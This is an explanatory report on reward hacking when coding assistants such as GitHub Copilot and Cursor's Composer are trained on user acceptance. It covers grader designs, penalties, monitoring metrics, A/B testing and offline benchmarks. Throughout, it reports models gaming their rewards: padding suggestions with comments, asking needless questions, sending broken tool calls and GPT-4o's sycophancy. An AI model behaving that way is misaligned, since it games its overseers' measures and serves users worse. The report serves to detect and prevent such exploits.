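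The penalty in *Correlated Proxies* covers the situations a policy reaches as well as its choices within them. For example, a coding agent might use one unusual early command to open files that the reference policy would never see. Each later command could look normal in its situation, so a penalty on individual choices would detect only the first command. For a single suggestion, the two penalties are much the same, because the programmer's code determines the situation.

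Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty without live users, in several of the simulated environments that Pan and colleagues had built to study reward hacking. In every environment, penalising differences in situations and actions together gave higher true reward than penalising differences in actions alone. Results with chi-squared also depended less on the strength of the penalty than results with KL, and the true reward was often higher.

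If live training only requires each new version to stay close to the one before it, small changes can add up. Suppose an exploit starts in 0.1% of outputs and each training cycle doubles its odds. After ten cycles, it would appear in about half. At Composer's pace of five hours per cycle, this would take just over two days. Keeping every version close to one fixed reference prevents this, but it also makes it harder for the model to adapt as programmers' needs change.

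### Advantages whose sign could change

A reference penalty treats all outputs alike, however uncertain the reward model's scores are. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adjust each output separately. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the average for the group of answers to the same prompt. Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. An error in the sign therefore makes training reinforce a bad answer or suppress a good one, while an error in size alone only changes how fast the model learns from that answer.

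Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily the sign could flip. A typical reward model converts an answer into a list of numbers h, its features, and then calculates the score as w · h + b, where w is a list of weights. With h̄ as the group's average features, the advantage is

A = w · (h − h̄)

If the weights are wrong by a vector of length ε or less, A can move by at most ε times the length of h − h̄. The smallest error in the weights that could flip the sign is therefore

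Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Take two answers that both have an advantage of 0.2, a typical one whose features are at a distance of 1 from the group's average and an unusual one at a distance of 4. Dividing advantage by distance gives Δ values of 0.2 and 0.05. With ε = 0.04, the typical answer keeps 80% of its advantage and the unusual one keeps 20%. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.5 and −1, so training pushes against the unusual answer as strongly as it would have pushed for it. The software chooses ε so that a preset fraction of each batch gets a negative multiplier. That fraction was 40% in one experiment, so the method reverses many updates as well as shrinking others.

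The researchers used the gold-model set-up to test the method on summarisation and on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the gold model ranked the trained model's answer above a reference answer.

| | Starting model | Ordinary training | Best of three other remedies | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
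| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings, though some of the other remedies had only one training run each. Its largest gain over ordinary training was with the smallest model. There, gold reward under ordinary training peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then declined, and the proxy's accuracy in comparing the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing. With SignCert-PO, the accuracy stayed around 60%. The method added almost no training time.

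The method still needed a KL penalty. With a very weak penalty (β = 0.001), the gold reward collapsed under both methods. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, which a developer working with real users couldn't do because they have no gold model.

SignCert-PO is also unlikely to catch a reward model that is confidently wrong. Meta's model of heart reactions learned a real association between farewells and hearts, so small changes to its weights might not have flipped the sign for a needless "bye". The method can't help when the reward comes directly from a keypress, because there is no reward model to perturb. Like the bounded reward and the chi-squared penalty, it has no published test on live users.

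### Copilot's pass-or-fail grader

Microsoft's engineers designed the grader for the model behind Copilot's inline suggestions so that fewer exploits would earn a reward. The grader gives every response a reward of 1 or 0, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*.

A binary reward removes the incentive to make small improvements in the score. An edit that the language-model judge scores at 0.8 gets the same reward as one it scores at 1.0, so padding that raises the score from 0.8 to 0.9 gains nothing. An exploit increases the reward only if it turns a failing response into a passing one. The drawback is that a near miss gets the same reward as a useless edit.

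If the reference answer for a task contains no edit, the grader passes the model for making no edit and fails it for making any, without using a judge. If the reference contains an edit but the model makes none, a separate, more lenient judge assesses the response, because the engineers found that deciding whether to edit is a different judgement from deciding whether an edit is good. If the model also makes an edit, another judge assesses it against 14 criteria, such as correctness, necessity and fit with the developer's recent changes.

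The judge can accept responses that don't exactly match the reference. When the reference contains one edit, the judge treats it as the possible start of a good response, so the model can add related edits without losing reward. The judge has to recognise padding, because the model could also add unnecessary edits.

Fixed rules serve mainly to fail responses, for example when the output has an invalid format, is too long or breaks code that previously compiled. Passing these checks earns no bonus, so a model can't collect extra reward by satisfying a rule repeatedly, as it could with the patch-count bonus.

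Training also skips tasks that the model passes too rarely, with a minimum pass rate of 20% to 50% depending on the type of task. The engineers set this limit to avoid noisy and uninformative updates, but it should also reduce the effect of some of the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 5% of bad responses, and the model fails a task eight times. There is a 34% chance of at least one false pass, but only a 6% chance of two or more. A 20% minimum requires two passes out of eight, so training skips most of these accidental rewards.

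### Auxiliary graders

The main judge did not reliably catch the misplaced insertions that the engineers had noticed when using the model. The model could repeat the same misplacement across several edits in one response. For example, if a developer was adding a password field after the email field throughout a program, the model might keep putting it before. The engineers suspected that adding another instruction to the judge's 14 criteria would make it less accurate on the existing ones.

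They instead gave this fault its own judge, which runs only when an insertion is involved. If this judge fails the response, the reward is 0 whatever the main judge decided. Otherwise, the main judge's decision stands.

Vetoes make exploits harder but also reject more good responses. If the judges' errors are independent, a bad response with a 20% chance of passing the main judge and a 10% chance of passing the auxiliary one has a 2% chance of passing both. A good response that each judge wrongly rejects 5% of the time passes both about 90% of the time. Independence is doubtful here because the team used a general-purpose reasoning model for all its judges, and judges built on the same model may share blind spots.

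After the engineers added the auxiliary grader, the share of training responses with correctly placed insertions rose from 73.2% to 76.9%. At the same stage, they also included five copies of each of 355 corrected examples of the fault, so the results don't separate the grader's effect from that of the examples.

They later added a second auxiliary grader to discourage incomplete suggestions. When they had tried removing Copilot's separate completion model, accepted suggestions per user fell by 22.45%, and accepted characters still retained after 30 seconds fell by 18.99%. They suspected that developers were accepting promising beginnings and then rewriting them. The new grader fails suggestions such as a function header without a body or a test that checks nothing. A suggestion shorter than the reference can still pass if it is complete.

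The grader encourages longer code more carefully than a reward for length, which had led an earlier Copilot model to fill its completions with comments. After the engineers added the grader and a set of longer examples, the average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters. In live A/B tests, however, several later candidates still showed statistically significant drops in accepted and retained text, so longer suggestions did not reliably lead users to keep more code.

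### Which errors deserve a penalty?

The engineers wrote 17 rules for a well-formed patch. Thirteen cover *critical* errors, such as a line number that doesn't exist. These errors prevent the editor from applying the patch or leave a visible defect. The other four cover *suboptimal* patches, which work but are clumsy, such as a patch that deletes a line and then adds the same line back.

The team applies all 17 rules when preparing training examples, but the final reward penalises only critical errors. If a binary reward also penalised clumsiness, a correct but clumsy edit would get the same score as a wrong one. Training would then make the correct edit less likely, even though the user would have been happy with it. The engineers also speculate that a patch that changes nothing may help the model by letting it consider a location before moving on.

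The researchers compared 12 checkpoints on a test in which the model fills in missing code and automated tests check the result. Checkpoints penalized only for critical errors tended to solve more problems than those with heavier penalties and made about as many critical errors, but they produced more clumsy patches. The version Microsoft released solved 92.0%, 75.9% and 84.2% of the problems in the test's three parts, the best result in each. The checkpoints differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the lighter penalties.

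### Calibration on recorded reactions

To tune the main judge, the engineers ran it on recorded editing situations where they knew how users had reacted to earlier suggestions. They sorted its decisions into correct passes, correct failures, *false negatives* (good suggestions it failed) and *false positives* (bad suggestions it passed). An AI agent studied a sample from each group and rewrote the judge's instructions. The team repeated this until the results stopped changing much, which took 24 rounds.

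The judge's false negatives, good suggestions that it failed, fell by 8.4%, but its false positives fell by only 1.1%. The engineers don't give the starting rates or say whether these are relative changes. False positives matter more for reward hacking because a policy can learn to produce bad outputs that the judge passes.

The figures may also be too favourable. They come from the same cases that the agent used to rewrite the instructions, and the team reused those cases to evaluate the trained models. Part of any improvement could therefore reflect instructions that fit these particular cases. The recorded suggestions came from earlier models, and a policy trained against the judge may find weaknesses that those suggestions didn't expose. Meta's reward model for hearts had the same limitation.

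Regularly recalibrating the grader would help with this. GitHub engineers report that they routinely checked the outputs of an earlier edit-suggestion model for new signs of unhelpful edits and updated the grading criteria. That model's grader was also a large reasoning model. Nobody has published a comparison of policies trained with and without such updates.

Unlike the models trained with the three research methods, Copilot's 2026 model reached live users. In the A/B test of the first version that Microsoft chose to release, accepted suggestions fell by 2.63%, with a margin of error of 9.35 percentage points, and dismissed suggestions rose by 16.00%, with a margin of 19.10 points. Neither change is statistically significant, but the margins are so wide that dismissals could have risen substantially. The test also compared the new model with Copilot's previous set of three models, so it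 measured the effect of the whole system rather than the reward alone. The engineers never ran an experiment that varied only the grader's design.

### Fixed rules and model judges

A rule takes little compute and is consistent, and a developer can read exactly what it covers. But a model can exploit cases where the rule doesn't match what the developer meant. For instance, a check for repeated lines would miss a repeated block with one variable renamed. A language-model judge can recognise such a block as redundant, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

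*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined judge models that compare two answers, write a critique and name the better one. It checked their critiques against ones written by people. Even when the judge picked the right answer, its critique was wrong or focused on trivial points in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model. In one example, a judge had to choose the more comforting message for a friend who had lost his job. It criticised "I'm so sorry to hear" as too sombre and overlooked that the other message dismissed the friend's feelings.

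This happens because a judge choosing between two answers can often be right by guessing. Suppose a judge can assess 60% of cases and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses. A developer who checked only the verdicts would think the judge was fairly accurate. But a policy in training produces new kinds of output, and it may learn to produce features that sway the judge in cases the judge can't assess.

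These figures may not carry over to Copilot, because its judge scores one response at a time, the models in the study are older, and another language model compared the critiques. But the study's results are also a reason not to rely on a second judge to check the first. The researchers labelled 49 cases themselves and asked three language models directly whether the critique in each was sound. The best model was right 73% of the time and the worst 27%. The models were much more accurate when they could compare the critique with one written by a person, and the best reached 92% on the main points.

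Wang and colleagues then trained judges to match both human verdicts and human critiques, and these judges chose the better answer more often than judges trained on verdicts alone. Rewarding a judge for the share of the human's points that it mentioned tended to cause reward hacking, because a judge can raise that share by listing more objections. The researchers therefore used a measure that also counts how many of the judge's own points match the human's.

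## How do developers notice that acceptance has stopped measuring quality?

Better rewards don't remove every exploit, so developers have to find the remaining ones before or soon after a release. The acceptance rate is a poor way to detect them, because a model trained on acceptance will tend to raise it whether or not its suggestions have improved. To choose better signals, developers need to know what acceptance measures in ordinary use.

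### Acceptance and perceived productivity

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, asked users of an early version of GitHub Copilot how far they agreed with twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". They averaged each person's answers into a score for perceived productivity, then compared the scores with four weeks of usage data for the 2,047 responses they could match.

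| Measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Share of shown suggestions that the user accepted | 0.24 |
| Accepted suggestions per hour | 0.21 |
| Accepted characters per hour | 0.16 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 30 seconds | 0.06 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.00 |

Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation, but at 0.24 it accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users. The team was surprised that persistence did so badly, since a user who accepts a suggestion and then deletes it has wasted time on both. In hindsight, they thought a suggestion could be a useful template even if the programmer rewrites most of it.

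These correlations compare users rather than models. People who like Copilot may accept more of its suggestions, which would produce the same correlations even if raising a model's acceptance rate made nobody more productive. Ziegler and colleagues consider the acceptance rate useful for comparing small changes to a model but warn against optimising it blindly. Their example is a tool that cuts each suggestion in half and offers the halves one after the other. If users accept 30 of 100 whole suggestions, they might accept 30 of 100 first halves and then all 30 second halves. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 46% (60 of 130), but users press more keys to get the same code.

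The acceptance rate can also change without any change to the model. Among users in the United States, Ziegler and colleagues found an average rate of 21.2% during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. This relative difference of 11% is nearly as large as the 12% gain that GitHub reported for its newer completion model. A developer who released a checkpoint on Friday evening and compared Saturday's acceptance rate with Thursday's could easily mistake the weekend increase for an improvement in the model.

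### Retained characters and dismissals

GitHub added accepted and retained characters to its targets to avoid favouring many short, simple suggestions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a version in which the software checks what users have kept after 30 seconds and again after five minutes. It caps each user's total at 35,000 characters, presumably so that a few very heavy users can't dominate the average, and then averages across users.

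Making suggestions longer can raise this count of retained characters, though cutting them in half doesn't. Suppose a user accepts 100 suggestions of 40 characters and keeps 80% of the text, which leaves 3,200 characters. With a wordier model, the same user accepts 100 suggestions of 60 characters and keeps 60%, which leaves 3,600. The count rises by an eighth, although the user deletes three times as much text. Comments and repetitive code also count as much as any other text.

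Dividing retained characters by accepted characters would expose the wordier model, because its ratio is lower. But a model can raise that ratio by suggesting only short, obvious text that nobody needs to change. Developers are harder to mislead if they track the count, the ratio and the average length together.

A five-minute check also misses later changes. In the data from Ziegler and colleagues, the average user had left 64% of accepted suggestions unchanged after 30 seconds, 51% after five minutes and 46% after ten, when measurement stopped. The share was still falling, though many of the changes were probably normal editing.

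Dismissals measure annoyance more directly. Copilot records a dismissal only when the user explicitly rejects a suggestion. If the user neither accepts nor dismisses it, Copilot counts it as ignored. Most unwanted suggestions seem to end up ignored. In the latest version, users dismissed 1.74% of the suggestions shown as *ghost text*, which is faint text in the line, and 5.29% of those shown in other ways, such as a side-by-side comparison. A rise in dismissals is a bad sign, but dismissals are rare enough that developers need data from many users to confirm a rise.

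### Whether users check what they accept

An acceptance is weak evidence of quality if the user hardly looked at the suggestion. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *To Tab or Not to Tab* by planting wrong suggestions. They gave 55 students on a first-year programming course an hour to write a Java program with a tool that suggested one line at a time. The students didn't know in advance that the tool would occasionally suggest a line that didn't fit, such as one that counted down when they needed to count up.

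Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the Tab key also accepted far more of the planted ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is built in, because the planted lines count towards both rates and a student who accepts everything accepts all of them. But a careful student could have accepted every good line and rejected the planted ones, and a class of such students would not have shown this pattern. In this class, a high acceptance rate was a better sign of readiness to press Tab than of careful approval.

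Neither rate was closely correlated with the number of tests the students' programs passed (−0.10 for pressing Tab and −0.17 for accepting planted lines). The study covers one exercise at one university, and the students' credit didn't depend on their results, so professionals working on their own code may check more carefully. To the extent that they don't, training on live feedback rewards good and bad suggestions alike. Feedback from users who accept nearly everything then trains the model to show more suggestions but provides very little information about which ones to show.

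Some acceptances may be accidental. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a small survey during an internal test in which Copilot users complained that suggestions intercepted the Tab or Enter key. Someone who meant to indent a line could have accepted a suggestion instead.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Perceived productivity, the measure Ziegler and colleagues used, can be wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR, an organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI tools. When they used them, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet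 models.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%).

The slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). METR regards both estimates as unreliable and likely to understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

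The follow-up did not overturn the finding that developers can misjudge their own speed, and METR still treats such estimates with caution. The original trial was small and its participants could also use chat and agents, so it can't show how far Copilot users misjudge their speed. But it shows that a whole group of experienced programmers can believe a tool is saving them time when it is slowing them down. If users of a live-trained model made the same mistake, their acceptances would look like success even though the model was slowing them down.

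### How much of acceptance belongs to the editor

Users react to a suggestion's timing and appearance as well as its content. In the A/B tests in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Microsoft's engineers changed the editor while keeping the model fixed. If a user ignored some ghost text and moved the cursor away, the editor kept the suggestion and could later show it again in a different form. One change hid these repeats, which reduced dismissals by 22.40% but caused no statistically significant change in accepted suggestions or retained text. Live training that penalised dismissals would have given the same model noticeably better rewards as soon as the repeats were hidden.

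The editor supplies a guess at the start of the model's response, which lets the model confirm several words at once instead of writing them one by one. In another test, going back to an older kind of guess made suggestions appear 11.44% later and reduced the number accepted by 7.87%. The slowdown may not be the only cause of the drop in acceptances, because the average response also contained 12.67% fewer tokens.

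Another test turned off a feature that shows the relevant part of a long suggestion first and reveals the rest gradually. Without it, users accepted 10.22% fewer suggestions, but the amount of text they kept after 30 seconds fell by only 1.29%, well within the margin of error. This may be because gradual display splits the same text into more acceptances, much like the tool that cuts suggestions in half. The engineers don't discuss this possibility, and the margin of error is wide enough that retained text could have fallen by several per cent.

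The engineers then tested their final model, which replaced an earlier editing model and a separate completion model. They tested it first with the editor unchanged, then with four changes to the editor, including the faster guess and hiding repeats. The table shows percentage changes with 95% margins of error.

| | Hiding repeats, same model | New model alone | New model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
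| Shown | −5.31 ± 5.35 | +7.73 ± 6.85\* | +4.78 ± 6.22 |
| Accepted | −1.53 ± 5.91 | +2.92 ± 7.50 | +4.43 ± 7.41 |
| Dismissed | −22.40 ± 8.87\*\* | +12.24 ± 12.20\* | −10.06 ± 9.85\* |
| Ignored | −5.77 ± 5.30\* | +9.31 ± 6.91\* | +5.64 ± 6.05 |
| Retained characters, 30 seconds | +1.41 ± 5.77 | −13.27 ± 7.45\*\* | −3.25 ± 5.67 |
| Retained characters, 5 minutes | +2.03 ± 6.07 | −11.56 ± 7.83\*\* | −2.42 ± 6.00 |

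\* Significant at the 5% level. \*\* Also significant after correction for testing 12 metrics.

With the new model alone, users accepted slightly more suggestions than before, so a developer watching only acceptance would have seen nothing wrong. But retained text fell by more than a tenth, and dismissals rose.

Dismissals fell by 10.06% with the editor changes, but the evidence for this is weak. The engineers report 12 metrics for each test. If the metrics were independent and none had changed, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The usual correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics, which gives about 0.4%. Neither the drop in dismissals (p = 4.53%) nor the 12.24% rise with the new model alone (p = 4.92%) comes close to meeting that threshold. The effect of hiding repeats and the loss of retained text are still significant after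 the correction.

The results also suggest that dismissals fell because the editor hid repeats. The test of that change and the test of the complete system shared a treatment group, so their results can be combined to estimate how the new system would have done without it. The complete system had 0.90 times as many dismissals as the old system and 0.78 times as many as the same system with repeats showing. Dividing 0.90 by 0.78 gives about 1.15, so without hiding repeats, the new system would have had about 15% more dismissals than the old one.

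### Monitoring behaviour

The remaining checks don't rely on acceptance alone. The simplest is to record how often the model takes each kind of action, such as making an edit or asking a question, whether or not users approve. Cursor used this check to notice that Composer was making fewer edits and asking more questions. Training doesn't directly keep these rates steady unless the reward includes them, so an unexplained change can be an early sign of an exploit.

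Microsoft's engineers take similar measurements offline, on a fixed set of recorded editing situations. They track how often a model makes no edit, how much text it inserts and how the editor would display the edit. The final model made no edit in 47.10% of these situations, compared with 55.46% for the earlier editing model. The new model also had to handle completion, which calls for more suggestions, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. Someone who knows what the team intended has to interpret each change.

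Monitoring misses any behaviour that nobody has thought to count. An average can also hide a problem. If the acceptance rate halves in a programming language that accounts for 2% of suggestions, the overall rate falls by only about 1%. Ziegler and colleagues recommend checking languages, editors and regions separately, and holding back changes that improve the overall figure but make one group's results worse.

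### Regression suites

Like Jackson and colleagues, Copilot's engineers run regression suites before a release. One Copilot suite replays recorded editing sessions, including situations where an earlier model made an undesirable suggestion. The new model passes those if it doesn't repeat the mistake. GitHub also builds and tests programs that contain the model's completions, but has found that code can pass these tests without being what developers prefer.

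Test suites catch recurring problems much more reliably than new ones. If the coding tasks in a suite are all clearly worded, for example, Composer might never ask an unnecessary question during testing. OpenAI's offline tests likewise missed sycophancy in GPT-4o because none of the tests required for deployment measured it.

Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. If every new version were 0.5% worse than the last, a difference too small for the suite to detect, the model would be about 14% worse after thirty versions, even though each had passed. Composer would go through that many versions in less than a week. Comparing each version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor would reveal the decline. Cursor doesn't say which comparison it uses.

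### Copilot's 19-case check

Microsoft's engineers needed a test they could run on every candidate checkpoint. They collected 19 cases that represented failures found in internal testing, including misplaced insertions. For each case, a language model grades the candidate's response pass or fail by comparing it with examples of desired and undesired responses. If a checkpoint does well, the engineers also test neighbouring checkpoints, sometimes only ten training steps apart.

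*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that the model passed 13 of the 19 cases before reinforcement learning and all 19 afterwards. This overstates the improvement, because the engineers used the same cases to choose the checkpoint. Scores varied a good deal between neighbouring checkpoints, so the chosen checkpoint's score may be partly luck. If results were independent, a model with a 90% chance of passing each case would have about a 14% chance of passing all 19, and two or three of 20 such checkpoints would, on average, have perfect scores.

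A model doesn't have to pass every case to be released, either. Every version of the final model that the engineers evaluated failed one case by duplicating code. They reviewed the failure, judged its effect to be limited, and accepted it in return for more accurate completions, releasing the model with a score of 18. The check is therefore best at rejecting checkpoints with familiar faults. It can't show that a checkpoint is good, and the engineers don't use it for that.

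### Internal use

In the second round of A/B tests for the earlier editing model, two candidates met the engineers' quantitative criteria, both offline and online. But people who used them in the editor found that the candidates made suggestions too often, put insertions in the wrong place and duplicated code. The engineers did not release either candidate. In response, they built the 19-case check and made more use of recorded user reactions in their offline tests.

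An A/B test on real users can miss faults that testers notice, probably in part because the faults are rare. If a model misplaces 2% of its insertions and users reject all of them, acceptances fall by about 2%. The margin of error for accepted suggestions in these experiments was typically between 5% and 10%, so the test wouldn't detect the drop. Users may also accept a misplaced insertion and then move it, which counts as a success. A tester can recognize the problem without a large sample, after seeing the same mistake three times in an afternoon.

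Internal users also miss some problems, since they may work in fewer languages than customers and know more about the product. To widen the range, GitHub has language experts and outside partners try candidate models side by side in their normal work. Small faults and gradual changes are harder to notice. When Microsoft's engineers surveyed about 200 active users during the internal test of the final model, 25 replied. Three thought suggestions had improved, 22 noticed no difference and none thought they had become worse. The respondents knew they were in an experiment and were comparing that week's suggestions with their memory of earlier weeks. Even taken at face value, the replies are compatible with up to 11% of users having noticed a decline.

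Developers also have to give testers' impressions some weight when the numbers conflict, as happened with Microsoft's two candidates. OpenAI changed its launch rules to allow such impressions to count after it overrode expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

### A/B tests and guardrail metrics

Candidates that pass internal trials go to a randomly chosen fraction of users. Before each test, Microsoft's engineers name the metrics they hope to improve, and they accept a candidate only if it improves them without a statistically significant decline in any guardrail metric. The guardrails cover accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions, retained characters, and the share of users who accept suggestions on at least two different days. GitHub describes a stricter standard for its completion model, which it releases only when statistically significant improvements persist in real use.

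Guardrail metrics make exploits easier to notice, because a trick that improves one metric often worsens another. A model that interrupts more often may gain acceptances, but dismissals should also rise. A model that offers only short, safe suggestions should lose retained characters. Padding suggestions with comments that users don't bother to delete is more worrying, because it could raise the retained character count without worsening any guardrail metric.

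A bad candidate can pass a small or noisy test because the test fails to detect a significant decline. For the complete final system, the 95% interval for the change in characters retained after 30 seconds ran from a loss of 8.9% to a gain of 2.4%. A developer could instead choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and require the interval to exclude any larger loss. With a limit of 5%, the final system would pass on accepted suggestions and fail on retained characters. The engineers apply a similar rule informally by delaying a release when the results are too uncertain to rule out harm, but they give no fixed limits.

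They also tested 24 candidates across the project's two phases and reported results from the same experiments they used to choose the winners. A candidate that scored well by chance is more likely to win, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too large. Testing the winners again would correct this.

Live training complicates testing, because a week-long test would cover dozens of successive versions of a model like Composer. A developer could still give one group of users the continually updated model and another a fixed version. That would test whether live training helps on average, but it couldn't identify which update caused a problem.

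### Harms that take longer than the test

Even Microsoft's longest tests ran for only two weeks, and many problems with bad code appear later. A subtle bug may go unnoticed until a customer finds it, and duplicated code creates extra work only when someone has to change every copy. The colleagues who review or maintain the code may have to deal with these problems without using the tool themselves, so their reactions would not appear in the results.

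Users may also accept more while a tool is new, or check less as they come to trust it. If they check less, acceptance rises while becoming a worse measure of quality, and a short test would miss most of the change. Copilot's engagement metric, which covers two or more days within a fortnight, is also too short to detect effects that take months.

Developers can keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on an old version for several months and compare defects, rewritten code and time spent on tasks with everyone else's, but the group misses every genuine improvement in that time. METR's second trial also shows how such a comparison can go wrong, because the people who benefit most from a new tool may refuse to go without it.

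### Rollback

When a problem gets past every other check, the developer can restore an earlier version of the model, but only once someone notices the problem. Even after OpenAI decided to act, restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o took about a day. Restoring an earlier version also doesn't remove code that users have already accepted into their projects, and any later training on reactions to the bad version may reproduce its behavior.

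A developer who restores the old model but keeps the same reward can expect the model to learn the exploit again. Jackson and colleagues changed the reward in response to Composer's unnecessary questions. After a rollback, a developer who trains continuously would also need to decide which recorded reactions to discard, since careless discarding taught Composer to send broken tool calls.

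## How well do offline scores predict what users accept?

An offline test can greatly overestimate the *level* of user acceptance and still get the *ranking* of models right. For example, three models might score 80%, 70% and 60% on a test, while users accept 35%, 30% and 25% of their suggestions. A developer deciding whether to release an update needs to know the *direction* of the change, meaning whether users will accept more suggestions than they do now. A test that ranks very different models correctly can still get the direction wrong for two similar versions, because a small error is enough to reverse their order.

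*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* gives the fullest public comparison, covering five offline benchmarks and the live results of 20 candidate models. One offline measure tended to correlate with fewer dismissals, but none reliably predicted how many suggestions users accepted or how much text they kept. Two older studies of simpler tools and weaker models help explain why.

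### IntelliCode's fall from 90% to 70%

IntelliCode is a code-completion feature in Microsoft's Visual Studio. When a programmer types a dot after the name of an object, the editor works out which methods are valid there, and a model ranks them. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion* (Svyatkovskiy, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested models for this task on Python files from 2,700 popular projects. The best models put the method the programmer had written among their top five suggestions about 90% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues report that this rate, called recall@5, fell to 70% in live use.

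For the offline test, the team assumed that people write code from the first line to the last. Programmers often jump back and leave lines half finished, so the code around the cursor often looks different from a finished file. The team also split its data by file, so a model could train on one file from a project and be tested on another, an advantage it would not have with a user's private code. Both differences could have made the offline figure too high.

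A 20-point gap is large compared with the differences between the models. Even a rule that suggested the most commonly used methods regardless of the surrounding code had a recall@5 of 72% offline. If some models had lost 20 points in live use and others only a few, the ranking could have changed completely.

Svyatkovskiy and colleagues cite research at Facebook by Aye and colleagues, which found that models were less accurate live than offline, but that those that did better offline also did better live. They saw the same pattern when they gave their own system, IntelliCode, to about 2,000 users. IntelliCode's offline test therefore seems to have predicted which models would do better live, but not how accurate they would be.

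That is encouraging, but the task was easy to score. Each case had a single right answer, and recall@5 measures whether the list contained it, regardless of what the user thought of the list. Acceptance rates also depend on the product. Ziegler and colleagues report a rate of 27% for the early Copilot and cite 10% for IntelliCode Compose, a Microsoft tool that suggested longer pieces of code. They attribute the difference to the kinds of completion on offer, or perhaps to the interface, whose effect a benchmark containing only code can't predict.

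### Useful code that fails its tests

Longer suggestions rarely have one right answer, so benchmarks usually check whether the generated code passes a set of tests. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked 49 professional programmers how useful such code would be to them. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and five models of the time wrote the answers. The programmers saw each answer beside a correct solution and rated it from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "somewhat useful".

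Programmers rated 75 of the 77 answers that passed the tests as at least somewhat useful, along with 90 of the 213 that failed (42%). For example, one function for counting even and odd numbers failed its tests, but a programmer could fix it by adding a call to the absolute value function. Ratings of usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with ratings of the effort needed to fix the code.

Here the offline score was too low. The tests passed 27% of the answers, but programmers found 57% of the answers useful. IntelliCode's offline score was too high, so a developer can't correct offline scores by always adjusting them in the same direction.

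Near misses can change the ranking too. Suppose model A passes the tests on 50 problems out of 100 and its failures are worthless. Model B passes only 40, but half of its 60 failures are easy to repair. A scores higher on the tests, but a programmer would get 50 useful answers from A and 70 from B.

Dibia and colleagues therefore tried giving partial credit. They scored an answer 1 if it passed the tests and otherwise by its similarity to the correct solution, measured by how many characters a person would have to change. This combined score correlated at 0.70 with usefulness ratings, compared with 0.62 for the tests alone and 0.48 for similarity alone. They designed the score after looking at the same ratings, so it might do less well on new ones.

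The 42% is probably too high for ordinary failures, because the researchers deliberately chose many problems on which tests and similarity disagreed. The ratings were also opinions about isolated exercises from people who could see the right answer, and 59% of the respondents had never used an AI coding assistant. Current models also fail less often. On Copilot's version of HumanEval, which asks the model to fill a gap in a solution, the 2026 model solved 82% to 94% of the problems, depending on the shape of the gap. When models fail less often, the usefulness of their failures matters less, but the differences between models are also smaller and harder for a benchmark to detect.

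### Copilot's benchmarks

Microsoft's engineers use several offline measures. Augmented HumanEval, the gap-filling test, shows whether a model can complete code correctly. Output View Kind records the kind of output a model tends to produce, including how often it suggests nothing, but not its quality. The 19-case check, Qualitative Must-Haves, screens for faults the engineers have seen before.

Simulation Tests replay a recorded editing session up to a certain moment and then prompt the candidate for a suggestion. People have labelled some possible suggestions as good (1 point), acceptable (0.1) or bad (0), and a language model scores any suggestion that matches none of them. The total covers cases where a suggestion is essential or welcome. A separate figure gives the share of cases where the candidate avoided a suggestion the team considers undesirable.

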